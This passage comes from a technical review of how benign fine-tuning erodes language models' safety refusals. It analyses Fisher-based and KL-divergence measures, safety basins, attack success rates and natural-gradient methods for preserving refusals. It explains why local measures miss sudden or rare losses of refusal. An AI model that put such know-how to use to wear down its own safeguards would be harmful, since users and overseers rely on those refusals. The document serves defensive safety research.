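Much of the weakness in the overall correlation comes from combining different tasks. Within a single task, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Llama forgot nothing at a divergence of 70.6 on Countdown but lost 34.6 points at 39.3 on MMLU. Tasks with longer answers can have much larger divergences, so a divergence that signals severe forgetting after training on one task may be harmless after training on another.

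Even within a task, KL divergence mostly distinguishes RL from supervised fine-tuning. In six cases, the same model received both kinds of supervised training on the same task, and the run with the higher divergence forgot more in only two of them. The estimates used just 100 examples, so noise may explain some of the close cases.

### The direction of a change without its length

*MIXSD* (2026) offers the strongest evidence for weighting changes in a language model by the Fisher matrix. The study fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 on new facts or arithmetic rules and measured how much accuracy the models lost on five general benchmarks. It compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with its own method, which trains the model on a mixture of tokens that the original model generates, some with the new fact in its context and the rest without it. In a third method, the model writes its own answers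 and learns from a copy of itself that has the fact in its context.

The study's main measure, which it calls the Fisher alignment ratio, is

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar F}\cdot\frac{\sum_i F_i\,\Delta\theta_i^2}{\sum_i \Delta\theta_i^2}$$

Here $F_i$ is the entry for weight $i$ on the diagonal of an empirical Fisher matrix, and $\bar F$ is the average of these entries. The second fraction is the average sensitivity along the direction of the weight change. Dividing it by $\bar F$ compares it with the average sensitivity of all the weights. A ratio above 1 means training moved the more sensitive weights further than a random change would.

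In the earlier two-weight model, the diagonal entries are 9 and 0.0009, so their average is about 4.5. Lowering $a$ gives a ratio of 2, and raising $b$ gives a ratio of 0.0002. The ratio is the same whether $a$ falls by 0.001, which barely affects refusals, or by 1, which nearly eliminates them. The ratio therefore depends only on the direction of the change, whereas the Fisher distance and the Overlap Score grow with its length.

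Forgetting had a correlation of 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10 with squared raw distance for the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models, and of 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57 with the alignment ratio. Each correlation is based on 40 to 45 checkpoints, which aren't independent because many come from the same training runs. The ratio also had an advantage over raw distance, because the study computed the Fisher matrix on 979 examples from the same five benchmarks it used to measure forgetting.

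*MIXSD* doesn't report a correlation for the Fisher distance, but multiplying the ratio by the squared raw distance gives the squared Fisher distance, up to a constant for each model size. The paper provides both numbers for 12 fully trained models of each size. The table compares the reported correlations with those for the 12 models.

| Model size and set of checkpoints | Squared raw distance | Squared Fisher distance | Alignment ratio |
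|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, all checkpoints | 0.34 | not reported | 0.56 |
| 1.7B, fully trained | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 1.7B, fully trained, by rank | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| 4B, all checkpoints | 0.02 | not reported | 0.82 |
| 4B, fully trained | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| 4B, fully trained, by rank | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 8B, all checkpoints | 0.10 | not reported | 0.57 |
| 8B, fully trained | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
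| 8B, fully trained, by rank | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The Fisher distance does slightly better than raw distance in five of the six comparisons, but its correlations are mostly weak. With 12 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to differ significantly from zero. The alignment ratio's high correlations for the two larger models depend heavily on a few models that forgot a lot, and they shrink when the models are ranked.

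Accounting for direction improves the Fisher distance little here because the lengths vary much more than the ratios. Among the fully trained 1.7B models, the largest squared raw distance was 40 times the smallest, while the largest ratio was less than three times the smallest. The models that learned from their own answers often moved the furthest without forgetting the most, which lowers the correlation for both distances.

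This estimate can miss large differences in forgetting, as it does for two of the 4B models. After training on arithmetic rules, the model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning had a squared raw distance of 16.6 and lost 66.0 points on the benchmarks, while one trained on mixed targets had a distance of 20.9 and lost only 3.4 points. The model that forgot more did have the higher alignment ratio, 1.14 versus 0.86. But the two squared Fisher distances differ by only about 5%, which can't account for a nearly 20-fold difference in forgetting.

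The diagonal estimate may be part of the problem. If every weight moves by the same amount, the ratio is exactly 1, regardless of the signs of the changes. Optimizers such as Adam make step sizes more similar across weights, so they tend to push the ratio toward 1. Any remaining difference between a harmful and a harmless update could then lie in how the changes combine, which a diagonal matrix can't represent.

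### Changes of similar length

Comparing changes of similar length is a more direct way to test whether direction matters. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Distance Is Not Enough*, a study of unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. They added random noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and compared the effect with that of several unlearning methods. The table gives accuracy on questions about cyberattacks, which the methods were meant to lower, and on MMLU, which they were meant to preserve.

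| Version of the model | Raw distance | Cyberattack questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| RMU, which redirects internal activations | 26.3 | 47.9% | 78.2% |
| Weaker random noise | 201.9 | 58.2% | 77.8% |
| Stronger random noise | 403.8 | 56.2% | 74.0% |
| Their pruning method | 443.4 | 42.9% | 66.8% |
| An earlier pruning method | 464.1 | 51.5% | 76.4% |

RMU moved the model about one-fifteenth as far as the stronger noise did but reduced accuracy on the cyberattack questions five times as much. The last three versions in the table moved similar distances, but their accuracy on these questions ranged from 42.9% to 56.2%. The noise comes from a single random seed, but differences this large are unlikely to depend on the seed.

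The experiment shows that direction matters, but not that Fisher weights identify the right direction. *Distance Is Not Enough* scores each weight by its size and by how strongly its input responds to the unwanted material compared with other text, then uses this score to predict whether unlearned knowledge will return after further training. Across 30 models, the score's rank correlation with the amount of recovered knowledge was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for raw distance. The correlation should be negative because a higher score should mean less recovery.

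Replacing the weights in this score with squared gradients, as in a diagonal Fisher matrix, gave a correlation of +0.57 on 15 of the smaller models, compared with −0.92 for the original score. The sign may be wrong because gradient-based unlearning methods naturally change model weights with large gradients, and further training reversed the effects of those methods most easily. This is evidence against using Fisher weights to predict whether knowledge will return, but not against using them to measure how much an update changes a model's outputs.

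*FIRM* (Shah, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested Fisher weights for merging weight changes from several separately trained models. Some of these changes removed hazardous knowledge, and one helped to preserve general knowledge. The merged model scored 48.3% on MMLU with Fisher weights and 24.5% with uniform weights, which is about the same as random guessing. But the uniform version also changed many more of the model's weights and made a larger update overall, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of Fisher weighting.

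A fairer comparison adjusted the size of each update until the models had forgotten similar amounts of hazardous knowledge. The Fisher-weighted merge then scored 51.3% on MMLU and the uniform average scored 48.6%, so the advantage fell from about 24 points to less than 3. Even this difference may not come from the Fisher weights, because the method also leaves out the 90% of entries with the lowest Fisher values. Shah and colleagues credit the combined design for the improvement and do not claim to have isolated the effect of the weighting.

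They also compared two ways to limit the damage from a merge: shrinking the entire update equally, or shrinking it most where the Fisher matrix indicates that general knowledge is sensitive. In two comparisons at similar levels of forgetting, the Fisher version scored 0.7 and 1.7 points higher on MMLU. These settings were selected, so the results suggest a small benefit but don't show that it is consistent.

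Raw distance can still be informative when training runs are otherwise similar. In *RAFT* (2026), a method that rewrites training data left SmolLM3-3B's weights 12.6% closer to the original than ordinary fine-tuning did, and the model kept more of its general abilities. But this single comparison between two methods can't show that the shorter distance caused the better retention.

### From lost skills to lost refusals

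These results suggest that a measure of safety loss should account for direction as well as length, and should use actual changes in output where possible. But KL divergence on the new task is a poor way to compare datasets. A developer choosing between medical and legal training data could get very different values simply because one dataset has longer answers. Two datasets could also cause the same divergence on their own questions but affect refusals differently.

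Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task because a large model has too many earlier skills to test. Safety researchers have less of this problem because they can measure KL divergence directly on standard collections of harmful requests. That should be more informative than divergence on a medical or legal dataset, although none of these studies tests it.

The results for lost skills may also apply to refusals, even though "forgetting" implies a loss of knowledge. *MIXSD* classified its smallest model's errors on MMLU after supervised fine-tuning on a large set of invented facts. In 50.7% of them, the model brought up unrelated names from the training data, and in another 48.0% it gave a short stock answer without reasoning. Only 0.4% were ordinary reasoning errors. Most of the apparent forgetting was therefore a change in how the model responded, not necessarily a loss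 of knowledge. Lost refusals seem similar, since Guo and colleagues could restore them with a few safety examples.

Refusals may fail more suddenly than benchmark accuracy does. Suppose a model always gives its most likely answer. If it gives the right answer to a two-choice question with probability 0.6, a KL divergence of 0.02 is enough to lower that probability to one half. If it refuses a harmful request with probability 0.99, reaching one half takes a divergence of 0.64. A model's confidence varies widely across benchmark questions, so its accuracy can fall gradually. But a well-aligned model is confident about nearly all its refusals, so the attack success rate may stay near zero and then rise sharply.

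Of these studies, only *Retaining by Doing* includes safety tests in its measure of forgetting. Each average covers five tasks, two of which test how models handle harmful prompts. Under GRPO, the average fell by at most 1.6 points for the two small models, which is encouraging for safety. But the average would also fall by only 1.6 points if the score on one safety test fell by 8 points and the other four scores stayed the same.

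Training a model on its own answers can reduce forgetting, but answers from the original model alone may not be enough. Fraser and colleagues found that a model lost much less safety when it trained on its own answers, and *MIXSD* reports a similar benefit for general skills. Tokens to which the original model assigns very low probability make up a much smaller share of *MIXSD*'s mixed targets than of ordinary targets. In *Retaining by Doing*, however, Llama lost more accuracy after training on its own answers to MMLU questions than after training on a larger model's answers. Supervised fine-tuning in that study caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

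## Why a distance measured at the starting point can mislead

Researchers usually compute the Fisher matrix once, at the original model, and then use it to measure a weight change that may be large. The resulting distance can be badly wrong even if the matrix is exact, because fine-tuning changes how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights.

### Confident refusals look insensitive

Suppose that a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.99. Lowering the logit of that probability by 4.6 brings it to one half. The Fisher value for the logit is $p(1-p) = 0.0099$, so the local estimate of the KL divergence is

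$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.0099 \times 4.6^2 \approx 0.10$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The exact divergence is 0.64, about six times as large. The model is insensitive only while it stays confident. By the time the refusal probability reaches one half, the Fisher value has risen 25-fold to 0.25, but the local formula uses 0.0099 for the entire move.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities. It also gives the Fisher–Rao distance, which updates the sensitivity along the way.

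| Starting refusal probability | Logit change to reach 0.5 | Estimated KL | Exact KL | Local Fisher distance | Fisher–Rao distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 1.37 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 1.51 |

The local distance ranks the three models in the wrong order. The most confident model must move the furthest before it stops refusing, yet its local distance at that point is the smallest of the three. A training rule that capped the local distance at 0.3 would keep the first two models refusing but allow the third to stop. The Fisher–Rao distance ranks the models correctly, but computing it requires a new Fisher matrix at many points along the path.

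The error is much worse with the empirical Fisher. When the target answer is a refusal and the model's probability of refusing is 0.99, the empirical Fisher is 0.0001, so the estimated divergence is about 0.001, or 600 times too small.

Researchers on continual learning, which trains one network on a series of tasks, met this problem earlier, for example in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018). Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, work out the details for the last layer of an image classifier. The Fisher value for the weights $w_k$ that feed the logit $z_k$ of class $k$ is

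$$F_{w_k} = \mathbb{E}\left[(p_k - y_k)^2 \left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w_k}\right)^2\right]$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the network is right and nearly certain, $p_k - y_k$ is close to zero for every class. In one of their examples, the matrix gave almost no importance to any of the last layer's weights, including those that produced the correct answer. The same small error signals pass back to the earlier layers, so the gradients there shrink too.

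### Flatter after safety training, but still fragile

Guo and colleagues may have seen this effect in language models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. As described earlier, this training lowered the largest eigenvalues of the safety Fisher about a hundredfold. It also brought the attack success rate down to 0%. They then fine-tuned every weight on 100 benign examples. The table gives the attack success rates afterwards, averaged over two seeds.

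| Model and benign data | No extra safety training | 256 safety examples | About 10,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

In all four rows, the models trained on 256 safety examples ended up less safe than the models trained on none. Even the larger safety set helped in only three rows, usually by a few points. At the study's batch size, five passes over the 100 benign examples take 25 training steps, compared with roughly 2,500 for the larger safety set, though the benign training used a learning rate 2.5 times as high.

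If the sensitivities had stayed a hundred times lower along the whole path, a move of the same length in the leading directions would have caused a hundredth of the divergence. Saturation would explain why the low sensitivities gave so little protection, but this is an inference. Guo and colleagues don't compare their Fisher estimates with the exact KL divergence, and they explain the damage differently. They also don't report how far the weights moved, so the models with extra safety training may have moved further.

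The choice of prompts probably exaggerated the flattening. The 100 safety prompts used for the Fisher estimate came from the larger safety training set, which the model had been trained on five times with explicit refusals as the answers. A model that has nearly memorized those refusals will have tiny gradients on them, even if its answers to new requests are much less certain. Measuring the Fisher matrix and the refusal probability on unseen prompts would show how much of the hundredfold drop is due to the choice of prompts.

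### Sensitivities that change during training

Fine-tuning on the 100 benign examples made the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher 11.2 times larger in the last layer's feed-forward block, while the eigenvalues in the middle layers fell. A matrix computed before fine-tuning would therefore understate sensitivity at the end of the network and overstate it in the middle. A total over all the layers could hide both errors.

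A simple case shows how much such a change could matter. If a refusal logit is a linear function of the weights, the exact divergence for a change $\Delta z$ in the logit is

$$D = \Delta z^2 \int_0^1 (1-s)\,F(s)\,ds$$

where $F(s)$ is the Fisher value after a fraction $s$ of the move. A constant $F$ gives the usual estimate, $\tfrac{1}{2}F\Delta z^2$. If $F$ rose steadily to 11.2 times its starting value, the divergence would be 4.4 times the estimate. This is only an illustration, because the 11.2 describes the most sensitive direction of one weight matrix, and that direction may have rotated during training.

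Guo and colleagues also computed refusal and compliance scores for harmful prompts after each layer by applying the model's output step to the intermediate activations. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher.

They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another during a run. Copying the aligned model's activations after the final layer into the fine-tuned model, at the position where the answer begins, restored 96.9% of the original gap between refusal and compliance. The reverse swap made the aligned model favor compliance.

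Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer controls the switch. The 96.9% transfer is weak evidence for this, because activations after the last layer pass through only a normalization and the output matrix before they become token scores. Copying them would transfer nearly all of the gap in almost any pair of similar models. The smaller effects of patches at earlier layers are more informative, but they are also hard to interpret, because each patch changes only one position and later layers can still use the unpatched activations at all the others.

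A simpler experiment gives better evidence that the damage is concentrated at the start of the answer. Forcing the fine-tuned Llama models to begin their answers with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% for the model with the larger safety set, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the one with 256 examples.

If rising sensitivity causes models to lose refusals, training that favors flat regions should help preserve them. Guo and colleagues tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM), which favors weights where the loss stays low under small changes. After 100 Alpaca examples, ASAM lowered the attack success rate from 67.5% to 24.5% for the Qwen model with the larger safety set, but only from 59.6% to 42.1% for the Llama model. After 5,000 examples, the rates with ASAM were 34.2% for Qwen and 49.4% for Llama. These results support the explanation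 only indirectly because ASAM flattens the fine-tuning loss rather than the safety Fisher.

### Curved paths and the fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues suggest that a measurement at the start can also miss later damage because the path of training may bend toward the safety-relevant directions. Their null model is the random move described earlier, which has almost no component along a few sensitive directions. If 1,000 of seven billion directions were sensitive, they would receive on average about 0.00001% of the squared movement. The null model therefore can't explain why benign fine-tuning often damages safety.

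The null model assumes both a random direction and a fixed Fisher matrix. Dropping the first assumption may be enough to explain the damage. If the fine-tuning gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, movement along them grows in proportion to the training time $t$, and the safety loss grows with $t^2$. Springer and colleagues set this case aside and ask what happens when the initial overlap is close to zero. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

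- The safety Fisher $F$ has $d$ eigenvalues of at least $\lambda$, and the remaining eigenvalues add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
- The initial fine-tuning gradient $g$ is nearly perpendicular to the $d$ leading eigenvectors, so $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$, where $P$ projects onto those eigenvectors.
- The gradient turns toward the sensitive directions as the weights move, so $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\| \ge \gamma$.

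Here $\nabla g$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. If the weights move continuously with velocity $-g$, their acceleration is $\nabla g\,g$, and $\gamma$ is the least size of its sensitive part as measured through the Fisher matrix. The path is then

$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g + O(t^3)$$

The first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions, so the second term can dominate there:

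$$\|F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta_0)\| \ge \tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon\, t - O(t^3)$$

Half the square of the leading term is $\gamma^2t^4/8$, so the safety loss should grow at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. Doubling the training time would multiply this lower bound by 16, compared with 4 for a loss that grows with $t^2$. Springer and colleagues also include a factor of $\lambda$ in the law, which is appropriate only if $\gamma$ leaves out the Fisher weighting.

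The result is a lower bound for early training that relies on strong assumptions. The original model must already give the ideal answers with the ideal probabilities, or meet the weaker local condition described earlier. Some models clearly don't meet this requirement. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* found that small random weight changes could make a version of the Vicuna chat model safer when it had no system prompt. The derivation also assumes smooth, continuous gradient descent, while developers normally use optimizers such as Adam with noisy, finite steps. The $t^2$ term overtakes the $\varepsilon t$ term only after a time of about $2\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon/\gamma$, and the expansion might no longer be accurate by then.

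The proof also has a gap. The error in the Fisher estimate of the safety loss can grow with the cube of the distance moved, and the distance grows roughly in proportion to $t$. The proof therefore subtracts an error of order $t^3$ from a term of order $t^4$. For small $t$ the error can be larger than that term, so the lower bound doesn't follow.

The law can fail in the earlier example, where the refusal logit is a constant plus $u \times w$. Suppose both weights start at 1, the model's refusal probability starts at the ideal value of 0.9, and the fine-tuning loss is $(u^2 - w^2)/2$. The gradient at the start is $(1, -1)$, which is perpendicular to the sensitive direction $(1, 1)$. The acceleration there is $(1, 1)$, which points along the sensitive direction, and $\gamma$ is 0.6. All three parts of the condition hold. But gradient descent in continuous time gives $u = e^{-t}$ and $w = e^{t}$,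 so $u \times w$ stays at 1 and the model never becomes less safe.

The bend does no harm in this example because the sensitive direction turns with the path. In an appendix on such rotation, Springer and colleagues require the coupling $\gamma$ to be larger than a constant for the speed of rotation. That requirement excludes the example, but the appendix's proof has the same cubic error. Real fine-tuning is unlikely to follow a symmetry so exactly, and curvature may well carry some runs into sensitive directions. But contrary to the paper's claim, the three conditions don't make the loss of safety inevitable.

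None of the paper's experiments tests the exponent or measures $\gamma$. They examine only whether the Fisher matrix has a few large eigenvalues and whether the Overlap Score tracks harmfulness. Springer and colleagues call the second-order calculation computationally prohibitive, which is true of the full matrix $\nabla g$. The theory needs only its product with $g$, and two gradients are enough to approximate that:

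$$\nabla g\,g \approx \frac{g(\theta_0 + hg) - g(\theta_0)}{h}$$

for a small number $h$. Taking the dot product of this vector with the gradient for each of many safety answers, then averaging the squares, would give an estimate of $\gamma^2$. To test the exponent, researchers could measure the KL divergence on harmful prompts after 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps and see whether it grows about 16-fold or about fourfold with each doubling.

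The existing evidence on initial overlap is inconclusive. Guo and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to a gradient from harmful data. For the Llama model with 256 safety examples, training on these Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples. Lower overlap helped, but much of the damage remained, as we would expect if the training path bends. However, the chosen examples were only the least similar to one harmful gradient, so they may still have overlapped with it or with other safety-relevant directions.

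### Safety basins and sudden loss

Even an accurate KL divergence may not show when a model is about to stop refusing harmful requests, because the safety basins described earlier have steep edges. When *Navigating the Safety Landscape* tested four chat models on 80 harmful prompts, the attack success rate stayed close to its original level for some distance and then rose abruptly. *AsFT* (2025) defines the edge as the point where the attack success rate passes a chosen threshold.

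The width of a basin in random directions is a limited guide to how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* proposed a score called VISAGE, the average safety margin over random weight changes. Llama-2-7b-Chat scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B scored 73.3. After training on ten harmful examples, their attack success rates were 85.2% and 89.2%, and after 100 examples they were 95.4% and 96.7%. The model with the higher score had the lower attack success rate both times, but there are only two models, and both had lost nearly all their safety.

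The basin also depends on the prompt. Removing the default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered one Mistral model's VISAGE score from 74.1 to 20.8 with no change to the weights. A developer who computes the safety Fisher with a system prompt could therefore miss damage that appears when a user runs the model without one.

Researchers disagree about whether safety is unusual in failing suddenly. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* found that general abilities declined gradually from the starting point, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also contrasts gradual loss of capability with abrupt loss of safety. But Chen and colleagues, in their study of basins, found flat regions for mathematics, coding and general knowledge as well as for safety. They attribute the disagreement to the scoring effect described earlier,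 because the older work measured capabilities with probabilities, and their explanation seems more likely.

Their own results don't show an equally sharp drop for every skill, though. Along one random direction, Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 halfway to the point of complete failure, then to 0.54 three quarters of the way there. Basin width also varied with model size. The 0.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 barely had a basin, while the 32-billion-weight version's was almost twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight version's.

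Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much safety any fine-tuning run can remove, in terms of raw parameter distance. It applies to a version of the model with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each weight. If the noisy original has a safety score of $p_A$, the noisy fine-tuned model scores at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\Delta\theta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B they use $\sigma = 0.003$ and $p_A = 0.9$. The guaranteed score then falls to one half at a raw distance of only 0.004. The noise itself moves the model by about 260, because it changes more than seven billion weights at once. One of the fine-tuned 4B models in *MIXSD* moved about 4, a thousand times further than the guarantee would usefully cover. The limit has to hold for the worst possible direction, so it says very little about an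 ordinary one.

A Fisher distance could narrow this gap by taking direction into account. But to predict a sudden failure, a developer would also need to know how far away the edge of the basin is in the direction of training, and the Fisher matrix at the center of a flat region doesn't contain that information.

### Averages that hide rare failures

The Fisher distance and the usual KL divergence both average over prompts. Suppose a model refuses each of 1,000 harmful requests with probability 0.99. One fine-tuning run lowers this probability to 0.971 for every request. A different run instead lowers it to 0.40 for ten requests and leaves it at 0.99 for the rest. The average KL divergence is about 0.0086 in both cases.

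If each model always gives its most likely answer, the first model refuses every request and the second complies with ten. If the models sample their answers, the first complies more often, 2.9% of the time on average compared with 1.6% for the second. A developer can't tell from the average divergence which of these situations has occurred, and the difference matters if the ten requests are all about biological weapons.

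Saturation makes the rare failures even harder to see in the Fisher estimate. For each of the ten requests, the logit falls by 5.0, and the local formula gives a divergence of 0.12, when the actual divergence is 0.86. The estimated average over all 1,000 requests is 0.0012. A single uncertain request whose refusal probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2 would contribute about a fifth as much to that estimate as all ten failures together.

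When both sets of weights are available, researchers can easily fix this by computing the squared distance for each prompt and reporting the largest values or the worst 1% alongside the average. Exact KL divergences for each prompt would be better because they don't saturate.

### LoRA and the choice of parameters

Springer and colleagues offer two explanations for the Overlap Score's failure under LoRA, neither of which they tested. The first is the new dominant directions mentioned earlier, which they call "intruder dimensions". The second is that LoRA's restricted updates might make the path bend more.

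The intruder explanation works only if the weight change is large. For a small enough change, the local formula gives the right divergence however the change came about, because it uses only the original Fisher matrix and the final difference in weights. New directions in the weight matrix can't alter the Fisher matrix at the starting point, so if they caused the failure, they did so by changing the sensitivities later in training. Full fine-tuning can have the same problem.

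Computing the Fisher matrix for LoRA's own parameters, $B$ and $A$, creates a separate problem. LoRA normally starts with $B$ at zero, so changing $A$ alone does not affect the output, and the Fisher values for $A$ are all zero. Suppose LoRA adds $b \times a$ to a single weight, with $b$ starting at 0 and $a$ at 1. If training raises $b$ to 0.1 and $a$ to 2, the weight changes by 0.2. A distance based on the starting Fisher matrix ignores the change in $a$ and includes only the change in $b$, which alone would move the weight by 0.1. It therefore underestimates the squared distance by a factor of four. Springer and colleagues avoided this error by applying the score to the change in the full weight matrix.

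Guo and colleagues' LoRA results fit the idea that the score fails to track harmfulness because of accumulated movement. For the Llama model with 256 safety examples, the attack success rate was 24.5% after LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples and 58.8% after 5,000. A Fisher matrix from the original model could be adequate for the shorter run but badly out of date for the longer one. Recomputing the safety Fisher at several LoRA checkpoints would test this. If the score still failed to track harmfulness with the updated matrices, the random projection or the size of the updates would be a more likely cause.

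## Natural gradient and limits on output change

A Fisher matrix may be accurate for the next training step even if it is badly out of date after thousands of examples. A training procedure can therefore recompute the matrix as it goes and use it to decide how far to move in each direction. The natural gradient, which the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari described in 1998, does this by limiting how much each step changes the model's outputs. This limit protects refusals only if those outputs include responses to harmful requests.

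### Steepest descent measured in outputs

Let $L$ be the fine-tuning loss and $\nabla L$ its gradient. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights along $-\nabla L$, the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given raw distance. The natural gradient lowers it fastest for a given KL divergence. For a small step $\delta$, one can replace the loss with its linear approximation and the divergence with its Fisher estimate:

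$$\min_\delta\; \nabla L^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta \le \varepsilon$$

Adding the constraint to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\beta$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $\nabla L + \beta F\delta = 0$. If $F$ has an inverse, the step is

$$\delta = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{-1}\nabla L, \qquad \frac{1}{\beta} = \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\nabla L^\top F^{-1}\nabla L}}$$

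With the second formula, the step uses the whole budget $\varepsilon$. Developers often choose the learning rate $1/\beta$ directly, as in the derivation in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016). The permitted output change then varies with the gradient.

Martens points out that the steepest-descent interpretation holds only for very small steps and doesn't explain why the natural gradient often needs fewer steps than ordinary gradient descent. He prefers to treat $F$ as an approximation to the second derivatives of the training loss. Under either interpretation, the method is meant to speed up learning on the current task and isn't designed to preserve earlier behavior.

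### Which prompts the limit covers

The usual natural gradient computes $F$ on the task being learned. When the task is medicine, it limits how much the model's answers to medical questions change, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how much its responses to harmful requests change. Springer and colleagues argue that KL limits in general have the same problem, because the loss of safety depends on divergence on the safety prompts, which may be very different from the fine-tuning data.

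A natural gradient step that uses the task Fisher can change refusal behavior more than an ordinary gradient step does. In the earlier two-weight model, the refusal logit depends mostly on $a$ and the logit for a correct mathematics solution mostly on $b$. An ordinary gradient step on the mathematics problem moves $b$ 100 times as far as $a$. A natural gradient step with a diagonal Fisher matrix divides the movement of $b$ by 9 and the movement of $a$ by 0.0009, so it moves $a$ 100 times as far as $b$. For the same gain in the mathematics logit, the natural gradient step changes the refusal logit 2,500 times as much as the ordinary step. In this example the model becomes more likely to refuse, but if $a$ had a small negative effect on the mathematics logit instead of a small positive one, the model would become less likely to refuse.

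If the full Fisher matrix were computed from only one problem, the natural gradient step would keep the direction of the ordinary gradient. With many problems, the step moves relatively further along directions that barely affect the task's outputs, because it divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. Some of those directions may matter for safety.

### The safety Fisher as the metric

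To protect refusals, the constraint has to use the safety Fisher while the gradient still comes from the new task. Suppose that only one direction $v$, of length 1, affects refusals, with sensitivity $\lambda$. The safety Fisher is then $\lambda vv^\top$, and damping $\mu$ makes it invertible:

$$(\lambda vv^\top + \mu I)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\mu}\left(I - \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\,vv^\top\right)$$

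This matrix multiplies the part of the gradient along $v$ by $1/(\lambda+\mu)$ and the rest by $1/\mu$, so movement along $v$ is multiplied by $\mu/(\lambda+\mu)$ relative to the rest of the step. This factor is 1/10 when $\lambda = 9\mu$ and 1/100 when $\lambda = 99\mu$. As $\lambda/\mu$ grows, the step approaches a projection that removes all movement along $v$.

In the two-weight model, a damping of 0.09 leaves about 1% of the movement along the sensitive direction $v$. Training on the mathematics problem then changes the refusal logit about 99% less, while progress on mathematics falls by less than 0.1%. Progress falls so little because the two skills depend on almost separate directions. If the task gradient pointed along $v$, the method would slow learning 100-fold.

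This protection is weakest for models that are most certain to refuse. At a refusal probability of 0.999, the sensitivity is about 0.1, so the same damping leaves 47% of the movement along $v$. Recomputing the safety Fisher during training would strengthen the protection as refusals became less certain, whereas with a matrix computed only from the original model, the figure would stay at 47%.

Inverting the safety Fisher is practical if researchers estimate it from only 100 gradients, one per prompt, because a standard identity reduces the problem to inverting a 100-by-100 matrix. For LoRA with 20 million trainable parameters, storing these gradients at 32-bit precision takes 8 GB. However, the estimate gives no protection against changes in directions that the 100 prompts miss.

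Damping also slows the loss of safety without setting a limit on it. A long enough run can still reach the same minimum of the fine-tuning loss, even if refusals are gone there. Kao, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Natural continual learning*, address this by adding a pull toward the old weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\left[\Lambda^{-1}\nabla L + (\theta - \theta_0)\right]$$

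Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\Lambda$ is the Fisher matrix of the earlier tasks plus a term from the prior over the weights that acts like damping. The pull changes where training ends, and $\Lambda^{-1}$ changes the path it takes to get there. Kao and colleagues show that the path matters even when the penalty on moving away is exact. On a small regression problem, ordinary gradient descent with such a penalty caused temporary forgetting of the old task. On a similar problem with two minima, it could converge to the one where the old task was forgotten.

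On image tasks, their method beat the other methods they tested in two of three settings and came slightly behind a projection method in the third. They also trained recurrent networks on six simple stimulus-response tasks. A penalty based on K-FAC, the factored approximation described earlier, failed at its theoretical strength when they trained with Adam. It matched projection methods only when they made it 100 to 1,000 times stronger.

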